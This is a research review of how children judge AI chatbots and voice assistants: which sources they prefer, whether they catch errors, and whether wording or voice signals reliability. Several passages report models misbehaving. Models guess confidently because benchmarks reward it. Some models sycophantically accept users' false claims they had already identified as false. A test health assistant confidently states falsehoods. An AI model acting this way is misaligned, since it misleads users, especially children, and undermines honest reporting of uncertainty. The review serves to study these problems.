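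Children's preference for machines on factual questions may not extend to health. *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots* (Sneller and Girouard-Hallam, 2025) describes a planned University of Michigan study in which 216 children aged 7 to 14 would judge answers to health-related science questions. The answers, from either a person or an AI chatbot, would appear on slides during a video call. In a later student report from the project, which has the same title and covers 125 children, the children preferred adults to chatbots. This result is preliminary, and the children judged answers on slides instead of talking to a chatbot. If the result holds up, children may be thinking about the consequences of a wrong answer, or they may be used to taking questions about their bodies to a parent or doctor.

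### Asking a source and accepting its answer

Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, let 30 five- and six-year-olds choose whether to learn about obscure animals from a person or an Amazon Echo smart speaker. The children were more likely to ask the Echo, but showed no significant preference in whose information they accepted. Thirty children are too few to rule out a moderate preference, but the result fits the idea that children find it fun to talk to a device whether or not they think it knows more.

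Haber and colleagues used a much larger sample and found that children preferred machines on both measures. They asked 143 American children aged four to six whether they would rather ask a voice assistant or another child science questions, such as how fish breathe underwater. Another 167 children chose between a voice assistant and a teacher. After each choice, the experimenter read out one explanation from each source. One explanation gave a cause and the other was circular, for example that the lights come on because the circuit is complete and electricity flows, or because the switch is on.

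Most children preferred the voice assistant to the other child and to the teacher, both when choosing whom to ask and when choosing between explanations. But the design favored the voice assistant, because it was the one each child knew best out of Alexa, Siri and Google, while the teacher and the other child were generic pictures. The experimenter judged whose explanation children accepted by asking which source's answer they liked, and a child can like an answer without being convinced by it. The experimenter also read everything aloud, so the children never heard the device's voice.

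Haber and colleagues suggest that children may not judge a voice assistant's explanations as critically as a person's. Their evidence is mixed. Children generally rated the assistant's explanations as good even when they were circular, but were evenly split on the teacher's circular ones. A high prior for the assistant would produce this pattern. But the quality of the explanations also mattered. In the comparison with the teacher, more children sided with the assistant across the five topics when its explanations were better. When the teacher's explanations were better, children were evenly split on who was better at answering science questions.

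In the first of Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch's voice-assistant studies, children's endorsement of an informant's statements predicted what they recalled later. A child who asks a machine a question out of curiosity but doubts the answer may therefore remember less of it than a child who believes it.

Goldstein and colleagues measured trust separately from the choice of source. They interviewed 131 fourth- and fifth-graders in Buenos Aires, mostly aged 8 to 11. The children imagined having three hours to prepare a presentation for their science class and said how they would learn about the topic. The topics were how earthquakes form, which most of the children knew little about, and "blickets", a word psychologists made up. In 74% of their answers, children chose what the researchers call platforms, a category that includes books. Since 88% of those choices were digital, about 65% of all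 answers named a digital source such as Google.

The children then rated their chosen source from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Children who chose platforms | Children who chose people |
|---|---|---|
| How much the source knows | 5.46 | 5.06 |
| How far they trust its answer | 5.06 | 6.14 |
| How much they expect to enjoy learning | 5.18 | 5.88 |

Each child rated only the source they had chosen, so the table compares different groups of children and does not show that children chose sources they trusted less. Children who chose people trusted people a great deal, while children who chose platforms trusted platforms somewhat less. The second group did not rate people, so they may have trusted people even less than platforms and chosen platforms for that reason.

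Some children probably chose a platform for convenience. Among those who chose one without expecting to learn much from it or enjoy it, about half mentioned lack of time or ease of use. One said, "I just ask Google and it tells me." Children who had chosen a platform were also more ready to try something else. When asked what they would do if they got stuck, they said they would carry on as before in only 11% of their answers, compared with 48% for children who had chosen a person.

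Answers to the blicket question also suggest that children's expectations of machines depend less on the topic than their expectations of people do. Children who chose people rated those people's knowledge at 5.48 for earthquakes but 4.81 for blickets, perhaps realizing that a teacher might not have heard of blickets. Those who chose platforms gave them almost the same rating for both topics, 5.52 and 5.39. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that children may see digital platforms as authorities on everything. Yet children were less likely to choose a platform for blickets (67%) than for earthquakes (80%), so thinking that a source knows more was evidently not enough to make them choose it.

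The interviews took place between November 2022 and November 2023, when few children of this age used chatbots. A search engine usually offers several pages to choose from, while a language model that answers aloud gives one answer. The findings are therefore better evidence of children's trust in digital sources generally than of their trust in ChatGPT.

### Does trust in machines peak in middle childhood?

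Several of these findings could mean that trust in machines rises in early childhood, peaks somewhere around ages seven to ten and falls as children become more skeptical. The rise has some support, since seven- and eight-year-olds favored the voice assistant for facts more than four- and five-year-olds did, and Girouard and Gelman describe a frequent preference for technology by age seven. But Girouard worked on all of these studies, the Google studies and the Michigan project, so together they provide less independent evidence than the same number of papers by separate teams would.

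Other researchers have not found the same rise. In Haber and colleagues' study, children as young as four preferred the voice assistant, and six-year-olds leaned more toward the teacher than four-year-olds did. In the robot study that Dolan reported, which covered ages three to six, older children also leaned more toward the human. In Sweden, six-year-olds asked ChatGPT about facts as often as eight-year-olds did. Goldstein and colleagues found no difference between fourth and fifth graders, but they did not record exact ages, and comparing two neighboring grades would reveal only a steep change with age.

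The choice of human informant may explain part of the disagreement. Haber and colleagues point out that four-year-olds may have little experience with teachers. Six-year-olds' greater preference for the teacher could therefore come from starting school, even if their opinion of the voice assistant is no different.

The same problem affects any study in which children choose between two sources. Suppose a girl expects Google to be right about space 70% of the time, both at five and at eight. At five she expects her mother to be right 80% of the time, but by eight she has found some gaps in her mother's knowledge and expects only 60%. She will switch from her mother to Google without trusting Google any more than before. Something like this may have happened in Sweden, where about 15 of the six-year-olds but only one eight-year-old said that their parent knew the most.

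The evidence that trust falls later comes from studies that measured other things. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Generative AI, the new Google?* reports that 89% of children aged 9 to 16 had used generative AI between March and October 2025, according to the European research project EU Kids Online. Many of the project's findings concern distrust, including children's fear that AI would give them invented or misleading information, but without a comparison with younger children, they can't show that trust had fallen. The Michigan children, aged 7 to 14, preferred adults, but only on questions about health.

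Girouard and Gelman found a sharp change with age in how children judge location trackers. Until about age 11, children thought almost entirely about how useful trackers are for finding a lost backpack or dog, and showed no unease about somebody tracking another person's belongings. Adults consistently disapproved of such tracking. This change concerns privacy, and someone who worries about being tracked may still believe a smart speaker's factual answers.

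Goldstein and colleagues also describe research by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch with children aged 4 to 12. Younger children tended to favor familiar people, while older ones relied increasingly on digital sources such as Google. If that trend continues up to age 12, reliance on search engines, at least, is unlikely to peak between 7 and 10.

Comparing children of different ages across studies is also risky because the machines have changed. MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa* describes earlier research in which Chinese children aged five to eight trusted teachers and peers more than the internet. It also explains that companies often programmed voice assistants to answer "I don't know" to questions about unicorns or Santa, which made them seem less trustworthy to children. ChatGPT can talk about unicorns at length. A six-year-old in 2026 may therefore start out trusting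 a talking machine more than a six-year-old did a few years earlier, and this could look like an effect of age when researchers compare older studies of younger children with newer studies of older ones.

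## Do children notice when a language model is wrong?

Children notice some of a language model's errors, mainly those that contradict something they already know or can look up. Teenagers in one science experiment did little better than guessing when they had to tell good explanations from poor ones. It is still unclear what share of a model's false answers children notice, because researchers have either not counted the errors children heard or tested something other than false answers.

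A child can get a sense of how accurate a language model is by using it, but only from the errors they notice. Its errors are often harder to notice than those in the naming experiments, because they can sound just like right answers.

### How unnoticed errors add to trust

In a running count of right and wrong answers, a child counts any error she misses as a right answer, which raises her estimate of the speaker's accuracy. Suppose a girl starts with Beta(9,1), so she expects a speaker to be right 90% of the time. She then hears ten answers, three of them wrong, but notices only one error and counts the other nine answers as right. She still expects the speaker to be right (9 + 9) / (10 + 10) = 90% of the time, although only 70% of the answers she heard were right.

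| Errors she notices, out of three | Answers she counts as right | Expected accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 19/20 (95%) |
| One | 9 | 18/20 (90%) |
| Two | 8 | 17/20 (85%) |
| All three | 7 | 16/20 (80%) |

When a child doesn't notice an error, she takes the answer as evidence that the speaker is reliable. If she hears three false answers and doesn't notice that any are wrong, she trusts the speaker more than she did before.

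Hearing more answers doesn't correct the child's estimate of the source's accuracy. If a source is right a share p of the time and the child notices a share m of its errors, her estimate moves toward 1 − m(1 − p). Here p is 0.7 and m is one-third, so the estimate stays at 0.9. After 1,000 answers, with 300 errors of which she has noticed 100, her estimate is 909/1,010, or 90%. By then it is also very hard to change. Ten noticed errors in a row would lower it only to 89%, whereas at the start they would have lowered it from 90% to 45%.

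A more careful child, who counted only the answers they could check, could still overestimate the model's accuracy. Children can mostly check answers about things they already know, and those are probably the questions a language model gets right most often. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time on questions the child could have answered and 60% of the time on the rest. The child would estimate its accuracy at about 98%, which is far too high for the questions they have a reason to ask.

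Children may also check claims more often once they have noticed errors. A researcher writing in Scientific American reports that even four-year-olds look for more evidence before accepting a new claim if they have already noticed misinformation on the same platform, while children who have never seen anything wrong do almost no fact-checking. A child who misses a model's first few errors may therefore be less likely to catch later ones.

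### Mistakes about a familiar story

Some of the best evidence that children challenge a talking language model comes from a summer program at five elementary schools in the southeastern United States. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 76 children aged seven to nine turn a favorite toy into a chatbot on a website called ToyTalk. The children chose the toy's job, personality and rules, then typed or spoke to the chatbot. A small language model wrote the replies, and the website read them aloud in a synthetic voice.

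The children had also read *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, so they could check what the toy said about the story. Before a lesson on AI mistakes, the instructors switched on a mode that altered details in some of the toy's replies, for example by changing three apples to five.

Many children tested their toys without waiting for an error. Sixty-eight children sent 2,539 messages, 496 of which checked what the toy knew. Sixty of these children sent at least one such message. Nineteen children included something false in a message, which showed whether the toy would go along with it. One child asked where the caterpillar found the two pears it ate on Wednesday, and the toy replied that the caterpillar ate them on Tuesday. The child later repeated the question, and also tried to persuade the toy that the caterpillar had eaten nachos.

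Xiao and colleagues found 58 episodes in which a toy did not behave as a child expected. In 36 of them, the toy forgot something or contradicted its own identity, for instance by getting its name wrong. Only seven episodes were about facts. Children corrected the toy in all seven, and in six they also kept challenging it and tested it again. When one toy denied that the caterpillar had eaten anything on Thursday, the child replied "you're lying" and told it to tell the truth.

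Seven episodes could mean that the toys made few factual errors or that the children missed most of them. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many false answers the children heard, so readers cannot calculate what share the children noticed. The researchers also counted an episode only when there was visible evidence of what the child expected. A child who believed a false answer, or who noticed the error and moved on, would usually leave no such evidence.

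The difference between names and facts still fits the idea that children notice errors they can check. A child who has named a toy "Will" is certain of its name, but may only vaguely remember what the caterpillar ate on Thursday.

Some of these children also seem to have been less polite than those who kept quiet when an adult made a false claim about nesting dolls. The two groups are hard to compare, though, since an exchange with a toy often counted as an episode only because the child objected.

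### Errors children can see

Children react strongly when a mistake is easy to see. In *AI just keeps guessing*, Dangol, Ramanan and colleagues (2025) held two design sessions in which 21 children aged 6 to 11 looked for errors in an AI system's solutions to visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed colored grids before and after a change, and the solver had to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Dangol and colleagues used pictures because errors in text are often harder to detect and spotting them requires knowledge of the subject.

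In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* (2025), the children solved the puzzles quickly and assumed the AI would too. When it failed, they laughed in disbelief, then became curious and asked it to explain itself. Its explanations often did not match its solutions. Children who think highly of AI can evidently still recognize its errors on a task they can do themselves, but children who ask a smart speaker about octopuses can't check its answers in the same way.

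Older children may be better at finding errors, though the evidence is preliminary. *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, a student project by Bakhtiari and Girouard at the University of Michigan, asked children aged 7 to 14 to compare statements from two adults, two doctors or two chatbots and say which statement contained an error. Younger children found the error less often. The project had tested 149 of a planned 288 children.

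The errors appear to have been grammatical. The abstract suggests that older children may have an advantage because they read better, so the children probably read the statements instead of hearing them. The age difference may therefore reflect reading and grammar skills more than the ability to spot false information. After finding the error, each child chose which of the two informants should answer three more questions. Those choices could show whether a chatbot loses children's trust over a small error unrelated to its knowledge, but the abstract does not report them.

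### Children using an AI app for their own questions

Outside a lesson, nobody tells children to look for errors. *Hey Curio, Can You Tell Me More?* (2025), by Sunhyo Oh, Chao Zhang, Lauren Girouard-Hallam and others, is about children's trust in Curio, an AI app that answers their questions. According to Xiao and colleagues, the children asked about many topics out of curiosity and followed up differently depending on how accurate they thought the answers were.

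Children can take part in research with Curio from home. Harvard's *Science and Curiosity with AI*, an invitation to families to join a Curio study, describes two sessions over Zoom. In the first, researchers ask the child what they think about AI and introduce the app. The child then uses it several times a week for two weeks, choosing the topics, and answers more questions about AI in the second session. Comparing the two sessions can show whether the child's general opinion of AI has changed, but not whether the child believed the app's right answers more than its wrong ones.

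Oh and colleagues found that children responded to accuracy, which is encouraging. But *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study among evidence that children often trust conversational systems too much. Both can be true because the children were responding to how accurate the answers seemed. A fluent false answer about an unfamiliar animal may seem accurate, so a child may follow it up just as they would a true one.

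### Answers that seem useful

Researchers were already worried about overtrust in the early years of ChatGPT, when most people used it by typing. *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (Solyst, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop that explored 26 middle-school girls' attitudes to ChatGPT and their ideas about how generative AI works. The workshop was small and language models have improved greatly since, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

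A later experiment, also with typed questions, measured how well teenagers could judge ChatGPT's answers. In *The Illusion of Understanding* (2025, revised March 2026), Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues gave 63 French students aged 14 and 15 six science problems each. The students could ask ChatGPT 3.5 as many questions as they liked before explaining the science in their own words.

Each problem came with a suggested first question, which was either precise or vague. The precise questions led to a good explanation 84% of the time, the vague ones 31%, and the students' own questions 39%. The students therefore saw plenty of both good and poor explanations.

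They rated every answer from 1 to 3. A 1 meant the answer gave no useful information, a 2 meant the information was general or incomplete, and a 3 meant the answer was what the student needed. The researchers separately sorted the answers into high-level ones, which were clear and explained things such as mechanisms, and low-level ones, which were vague, circular or limited to an isolated fact.

Students gave a 2 or a 3 to 75.9% of the high-level answers and 71.4% of the low-level ones. Their discrimination score was therefore only 4.5 points out of 100.

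Abdelghani and colleagues used another measure from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

d′ = z(share of good answers accepted) − z(share of poor answers accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A student scores zero if they accept good and poor answers equally often, whether they accept nearly all of them or almost none. A student who accepted 90% of good answers and 40% of poor ones would score about 1.5. The average student scored 0.07, which was no better than chance.

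These figures probably understate how well the students noticed faults in the answers. A rating of 2 meant that an answer was general or incomplete, which is close to the researchers' own description of a low-level answer. A student who gave a vague answer a 2 had arguably seen what was wrong with it, but the analysis counted this as accepting it. Separate figures for the 2s and 3s would be fairer.

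The low-level answers were also not necessarily false, since a circular explanation can be true and still teach a student nothing. The experiment therefore does not show how often teenagers believe a hallucination, but it does show that they seldom asked for a better answer. Only 14 of the 63 students asked any follow-up questions, and follow-ups made up 22 of the roughly 400 questions asked.

Students who were more confident in their knowledge of the topics were worse at telling good answers from poor ones, as were those with more positive attitudes to AI. Each student saw only about six answers on average, so individual scores were imprecise, and the link with confidence was only just statistically significant. If that link is real, feeling well informed may make students less careful without making them better at finding faults.

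Older students also have trouble with errors that are hard to check. The students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) mostly reported invented citations and information. The paper suggests that these reports depend more on which errors students detect than on which are most common. It also cites a study in which medical trainees were 55% accurate at detecting AI hallucinations, and 44% accurate in complex clinical cases. A child is unlikely to do well on a new subject if trainees struggle in their own field.

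### Chatbots that were secretly wrong

Ozturk and colleagues planted errors in chatbots that young people were building. The 115 learners, aged from about 8 to 18, made 119 chatbots. The 76 youngest used ToyTalk, by voice or text. The other 39 typed to their chatbots on LUMI, the full version of the platform; 24 of them were aged 10 to 13 and 15 were aged 14 to 18.

The youngest group matches Xiao and colleagues' sample in size, school grades and number of schools. The two groups are almost certainly the same children, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence about that age group.

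Learners wrote instructions covering their chatbot's purpose, personality and rules. When they sent it a message, a separate language model graded the instructions for clarity, coherence and how specific the rules were. If any of the three grades was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to include wrong information while keeping it fluent and in character. Learners could not turn this off, and the screen did not show that it was happening. The false replies stopped once the instructions had no low grades.

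This was a good way to expose learners to convincing errors, but a poor way to measure how many they noticed. Learners who wrote vague instructions received more false replies, so a count of the errors they noticed would also reflect how well they wrote instructions. Ozturk and colleagues do not report what share of the planted errors learners caught. In surveys, the two older groups said they knew more about hallucinations after the workshops than before, including how to identify them, but nobody tested whether they did.

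Some learners did notice errors. One middle schooler said that after the chatbot "started hallucinating a lot", they added a rule telling it always to double-check its information. The student thought this had helped a lot, because the chatbot's displayed reasoning now mentioned double-checking. But the new rule may have raised the grade for the instructions, which would have switched off the planted errors. If so, the student noticed the errors but drew the wrong conclusion about how to prevent them.

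### How confident children made their chatbots

The learners also chose how their chatbots would sound, using four sliders with low, medium and high settings. On the low confidence setting, a chatbot hedged with phrases like "I'm not sure, but". On medium, it suggested that the user check the answer, and on high, it stated the answer outright. The transparency slider controlled how openly the chatbot explained its reasoning and limits. The assertiveness slider controlled how firmly it stood by an answer when the user disagreed, and the fourth slider controlled its formality.

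| Average final setting (1 is low, 3 is high) | Elementary school, 44 chatbots | Middle school, 58 chatbots | High school, 17 chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2.68 | 2.62 | 2.29 |
| Transparency | 2.18 | 2.28 | 2.59 |

Elementary and middle schoolers set confidence significantly higher than high schoolers did, and transparency significantly lower. No elementary schooler chose low confidence. The gap in confidence was wider for chatbots meant to help with schoolwork. For these, middle schoolers set confidence at 2.69 on average and high schoolers at 2.13.

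This fits the research on people, in which children prefer confident speakers long before they credit anyone for justified doubt. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that younger learners may have taken confidence as a sign of trustworthiness. They also warn that the groups differed in more than age. The middle schoolers attended a two-day camp, the high schoolers met online over six weeks, and the elementary school children had daily lessons with their own activities. Nobody asked the youngest children what makes a chatbot trustworthy, so their reasons for choosing high confidence are unknown.

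A learner can also choose a confident voice for a chatbot while knowing that confidence isn't evidence of accuracy. One middle schooler turned confidence and assertiveness "way up" on a chatbot that was supposed to give wrong answers, because it had to "know that they're right, even if they're not". The same student set confidence to medium on a schoolwork chatbot so that it would accept corrections. The student used confidence to make a false source convincing, which requires a good understanding of how confidence can mislead people.

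### A wrong chatbot that children call trustworthy

That chatbot was one of several that middle schoolers designed to be wrong. Of the 34 chatbots they built for hobbies or fun, five gave incorrect answers by design and another five gave nonsense or went off topic. One student instructed a chatbot never to admit that it was wrong. Another student built both a "science GPT" and a "false GPT" and called them "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well".

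The abstract says that some students called their deliberately wrong chatbots trustworthy, but the results quote only this one student saying so. Ozturk and colleagues did not report how many others agreed.

The student's view is also less strange than it sounds. People might call a trick coin reliable if it always lands on heads, but they wouldn't want to use it to settle a bet. The student knew that one of the chatbots gave false answers and presumably did not believe them. If so, the student's trust in those answers was well calibrated, even though the student called the chatbot trustworthy. A classmate who tried the chatbot without knowing its purpose might believe its false answers.

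This kind of trust may be too generous even as a judgment of whether chatbots do their job. Ozturk and colleagues used a language model to grade 1,568 messages from 61 of the middle and high schoolers' chatbots on how well the messages followed the chatbots' designs. On a scale from 1 to 4, the middle schoolers' hobby chatbots averaged only 2.30 for serving their stated purpose. These grades don't measure accuracy, so a chatbot designed to give wrong answers could still score well.

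Younger children sometimes used "trust" in another way. An elementary school teacher described a conversation about a chatbot based on a character from a story the class had read. A child said they could not trust it because the character ate other people's food. The child was judging the character's behavior, which has no bearing on whether the chatbot's answers are true.

A child who says in a survey that they trust AI may therefore mean that it works as intended, that it seems nice, or that its answers are usually right. To find out whether children believe a chatbot's answers, researchers would have to ask about the answers themselves, including false ones.

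## Do a language model's wording and voice show how reliable an answer is?

A language model's wording gives some indication of how reliable an answer is, but its voice gives very little. A few current models decline most of the questions they would otherwise get wrong, so when they do answer, that is some evidence that the answer is right. Others, including some of the most knowledgeable, often guess, and their guesses can sound exactly like facts. Most of the evidence comes from adults reading text, so applying it to children listening to spoken answers is partly prediction.

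### How a device produces a spoken answer

When a child asks a smart speaker how many hearts an octopus has, many systems answer in three stages. A speech recognition program turns the recording into text, and a language model writes a reply. A speech synthesis program then turns the reply into sound, setting the pitch, length and loudness of each syllable.

Each stage usually passes on its result without indicating how uncertain it is. The recognition program may rate "hearts" and "arms" as almost equally likely, but it sends the language model a single transcript. If that transcript contains "arms", the child who asked about hearts may hear "eight", which is the correct number of arms.

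A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose a model is asked how many hearts an octopus has. It has written "An octopus has" and gives "three" a probability of 0.55, "two" 0.30 and "eight" 0.10. Many systems pick at random in proportion to these probabilities, and such a system would answer "two" in about three conversations out of ten. The model then calculates the probabilities of later tokens from text that includes "two", which makes a phrase such as "one for each side of its body" more likely. The false answer would be as grammatical as the true one and could include a supporting detail.

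The synthesis program receives the words "An octopus has two hearts" without the 0.30. It therefore has no basis for making "two" sound doubtful unless the text contains a hedge or the developers have added some other signal.

People's fluency varies with their knowledge because they often have to search for a fact or a word while speaking. A language model does much the same calculation for each token whether the fact is familiar or obscure, and the speech synthesis program doesn't have to search for anything.

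Some newer systems use one model that handles audio directly. It converts the child's speech into tokens, predicts tokens for the words and sound of the reply, and converts those back into speech. Such a model could learn to hesitate, since its training recordings include people hesitating. But those people were unsure about different things, so copying their hesitations would not make the model hesitate where it is likely to be wrong. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that spoken models share the reliability problems of text models and add new ones. For example, a model that can describe a recording accurately may still answer "yes" when asked whether a dog is barking in it, even though there is no dog.

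### What models know and what readers think they know

A model's "confidence" can mean the confidence its words express, the confidence its voice suggests, or its internal probability, which users normally don't see. A person's feeling of certainty usually affects both their words and their tone. In a machine, separate programs can produce the words and the voice, so one may be a good guide to accuracy while the other is useless.

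In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model's wording conveys its internal probability to people. For multiple-choice questions, they used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

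In the first experiment, 122 American adults read the models' answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

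| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal probability | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities were a fairly good guide to which answers were right, but little of this information reached the readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

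In the second experiment, the explanations varied in length and in the model's stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure). The 179 readers responded strongly to the stated confidence. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Children make a similar inference when they assume that a character who gives more detail about an invented animal knows more.

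Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the model's stated confidence matched its internal probability. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, so readers can use accurate statements of confidence when they get them. These statements did not help them choose better answers on the multiple-choice questions, probably because few knew enough to find an alternative.

The experiment shows that a model's wording can leave out useful information that the model contains. It can't show how much people overtrust a current assistant, because the models are now old and were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Their accuracy was that low because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' internal probabilities.

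### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. The researchers asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

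They show that producing true statements is harder than recognizing them. When plausible false statements greatly outnumber true ones, the result is roughly:

share of statements that are false ≥ 2 × error rate at telling true statements from false ones

The error rate on the right comes from a test in which half the statements are true, so guessing gives an error rate of one-half. A model that can't tell someone's real birthday from the other 364 dates will do about as badly as guessing on this test, and nearly every birthday it states will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also estimate that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model that has just finished this stage will give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. This suggests that a child is safer asking how many legs a spider has than what an obscure beetle eats.

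Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p, which is always better than zero. If a wrong answer instead cost k points, the expected score would be:

p − k(1 − p)

Guessing would then raise the expected score only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). A model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50% if the penalty is one point, or above 90% if the penalty is nine points.

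*Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Test scores are probably not the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate replies during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training then reinforces this style.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that a model can decline to answer instead of guessing. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Leaderboards have also begun to change. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave factual accuracy 10% of the weight in its main index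 and avoiding false answers another 5%.

### How often current models guess

Some models are now very good at declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on difficult factual questions in subjects such as health, law and science. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, including partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 15, its hallucination rate is 50%, even though only 15% of its responses were false.

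Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are much higher, at 59% and 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Yet Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the same test, so a model can know a lot and still guess often when it doesn't know the answer.

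The test also gives a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 and an accuracy of 68%. These figures are enough to estimate what share of each model's responses were right and wrong.

| Out of 100 difficult questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
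| Right | about 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | about 5 | about 22 |
| Declined or partly answered | about 37 | about 10 |
| Share of full answers that were right | about 93% | about 76% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers, but the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gave were more likely to be right. (The Gemini column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong. Carbon's score of 54 is a large improvement, especially since Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

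Children mostly ask easier questions than these. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which repeats easy questions to see whether models always get them right. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on just over 92% of groups of related questions. When one right answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%. Because a single mistake lost the credit for a group, the 92% score doesn't mean that 8% of Astra's answers were wrong. But it does show that even the best model sometimes gets an easy question wrong that it can get right on another try, and a child who asks only once won't know whether she got a right answer or a wrong one.

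Declining to answer is also different from hedging accurately. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, particularly on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Models that reason before answering gave more nuanced estimates. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models hedge poorly by default, though explicit instructions or extra training can improve this. Models may hedge poorly because they copy the way people express confidence in the training text, a possibility that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) discusses. If so, "I'm sure" may reflect how people usually write about a topic more than the model's chance of being right.

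### What a voice can reveal

*Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) lists the typical signs of doubt in speech: a delay before answering, more pauses, slower speech, a rising pitch at the end, a quieter or less steady voice, and greater variation in pitch.

In a talking device, these cues often have causes other than uncertainty. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* lists one model's response delay as about 3.2 seconds on one type of processor and 1.6 seconds on another. A child could think the slower device was less sure, even though both were running the same model. Delay may be more informative in models that reason before they answer, since they often take longer over harder questions. But a slow connection would cause the same silence, and a developer can fill it with a cheerful "Let me think!"

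Fillers such as "uh" are no more dependable, because developers can tell a model when to use them. One set of instructions in *MetaFaith* (2025) allows fillers only when they match the model's actual confidence, but a developer could also have a model say "uh" in every other sentence just to sound friendly.

Most research on how models express uncertainty uses text, so it is hard to say how well any current voice mode conveys doubt. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* mentions intonation and hesitation only as other ways to convey uncertainty.

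Synthetic voices can now sound very human. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of scam phone calls, people correctly identified only 37.5% of recordings as human or AI, and they were often confident when they were wrong. A child talking to a smart speaker usually knows that it is a machine, but she may still hear the same smooth, assured manner as in an adult who knows the answer.

### Models that change their answers

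A listener can test a person's confidence by questioning their answer and seeing whether they stand by it. This works less well with language models, because some tend to agree with whatever the user says.

Researchers writing in Stuff (2026) describe testing five leading models on 1,000 popular movies and 1,000 popular novels. Each model first produced true and false statements about a movie or book, then tried to verify them in a separate conversation. A user then brought up the false claims as if they were true, for example by saying "I really love the scene where..." The claims included plausible references to Hitler, dinosaurs or time machines.

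RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that models sometimes accepted claims they had already identified as false. Claude resisted these claims best, ChatGPT and Grok did moderately well, and Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated falsehoods nearly half the time. The audit may have used older versions of Gemini than the ones that are now good at declining to answer, but either way, knowing when to decline is a separate ability from standing by an answer.

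This is a particular problem for children who have a mistaken belief. If a girl says she loves how octopuses have two hearts, the speaker may agree, and she may count this as a second opinion when it only repeats her own. The children who tested their ToyTalk toys with false claims already knew the caterpillar's story, so they could tell when a toy agreed with a mistake.

A change of answer also doesn't prove that the first answer was wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and, when challenged, changes 40% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. After it changes an answer, there is still a 76% chance that the first one was right.

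### Conversational style and checking

Conversational wording can make adults more trusting without making the answers more accurate. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an online experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people each put one question to what they thought was a new AI health assistant. The assistant always gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

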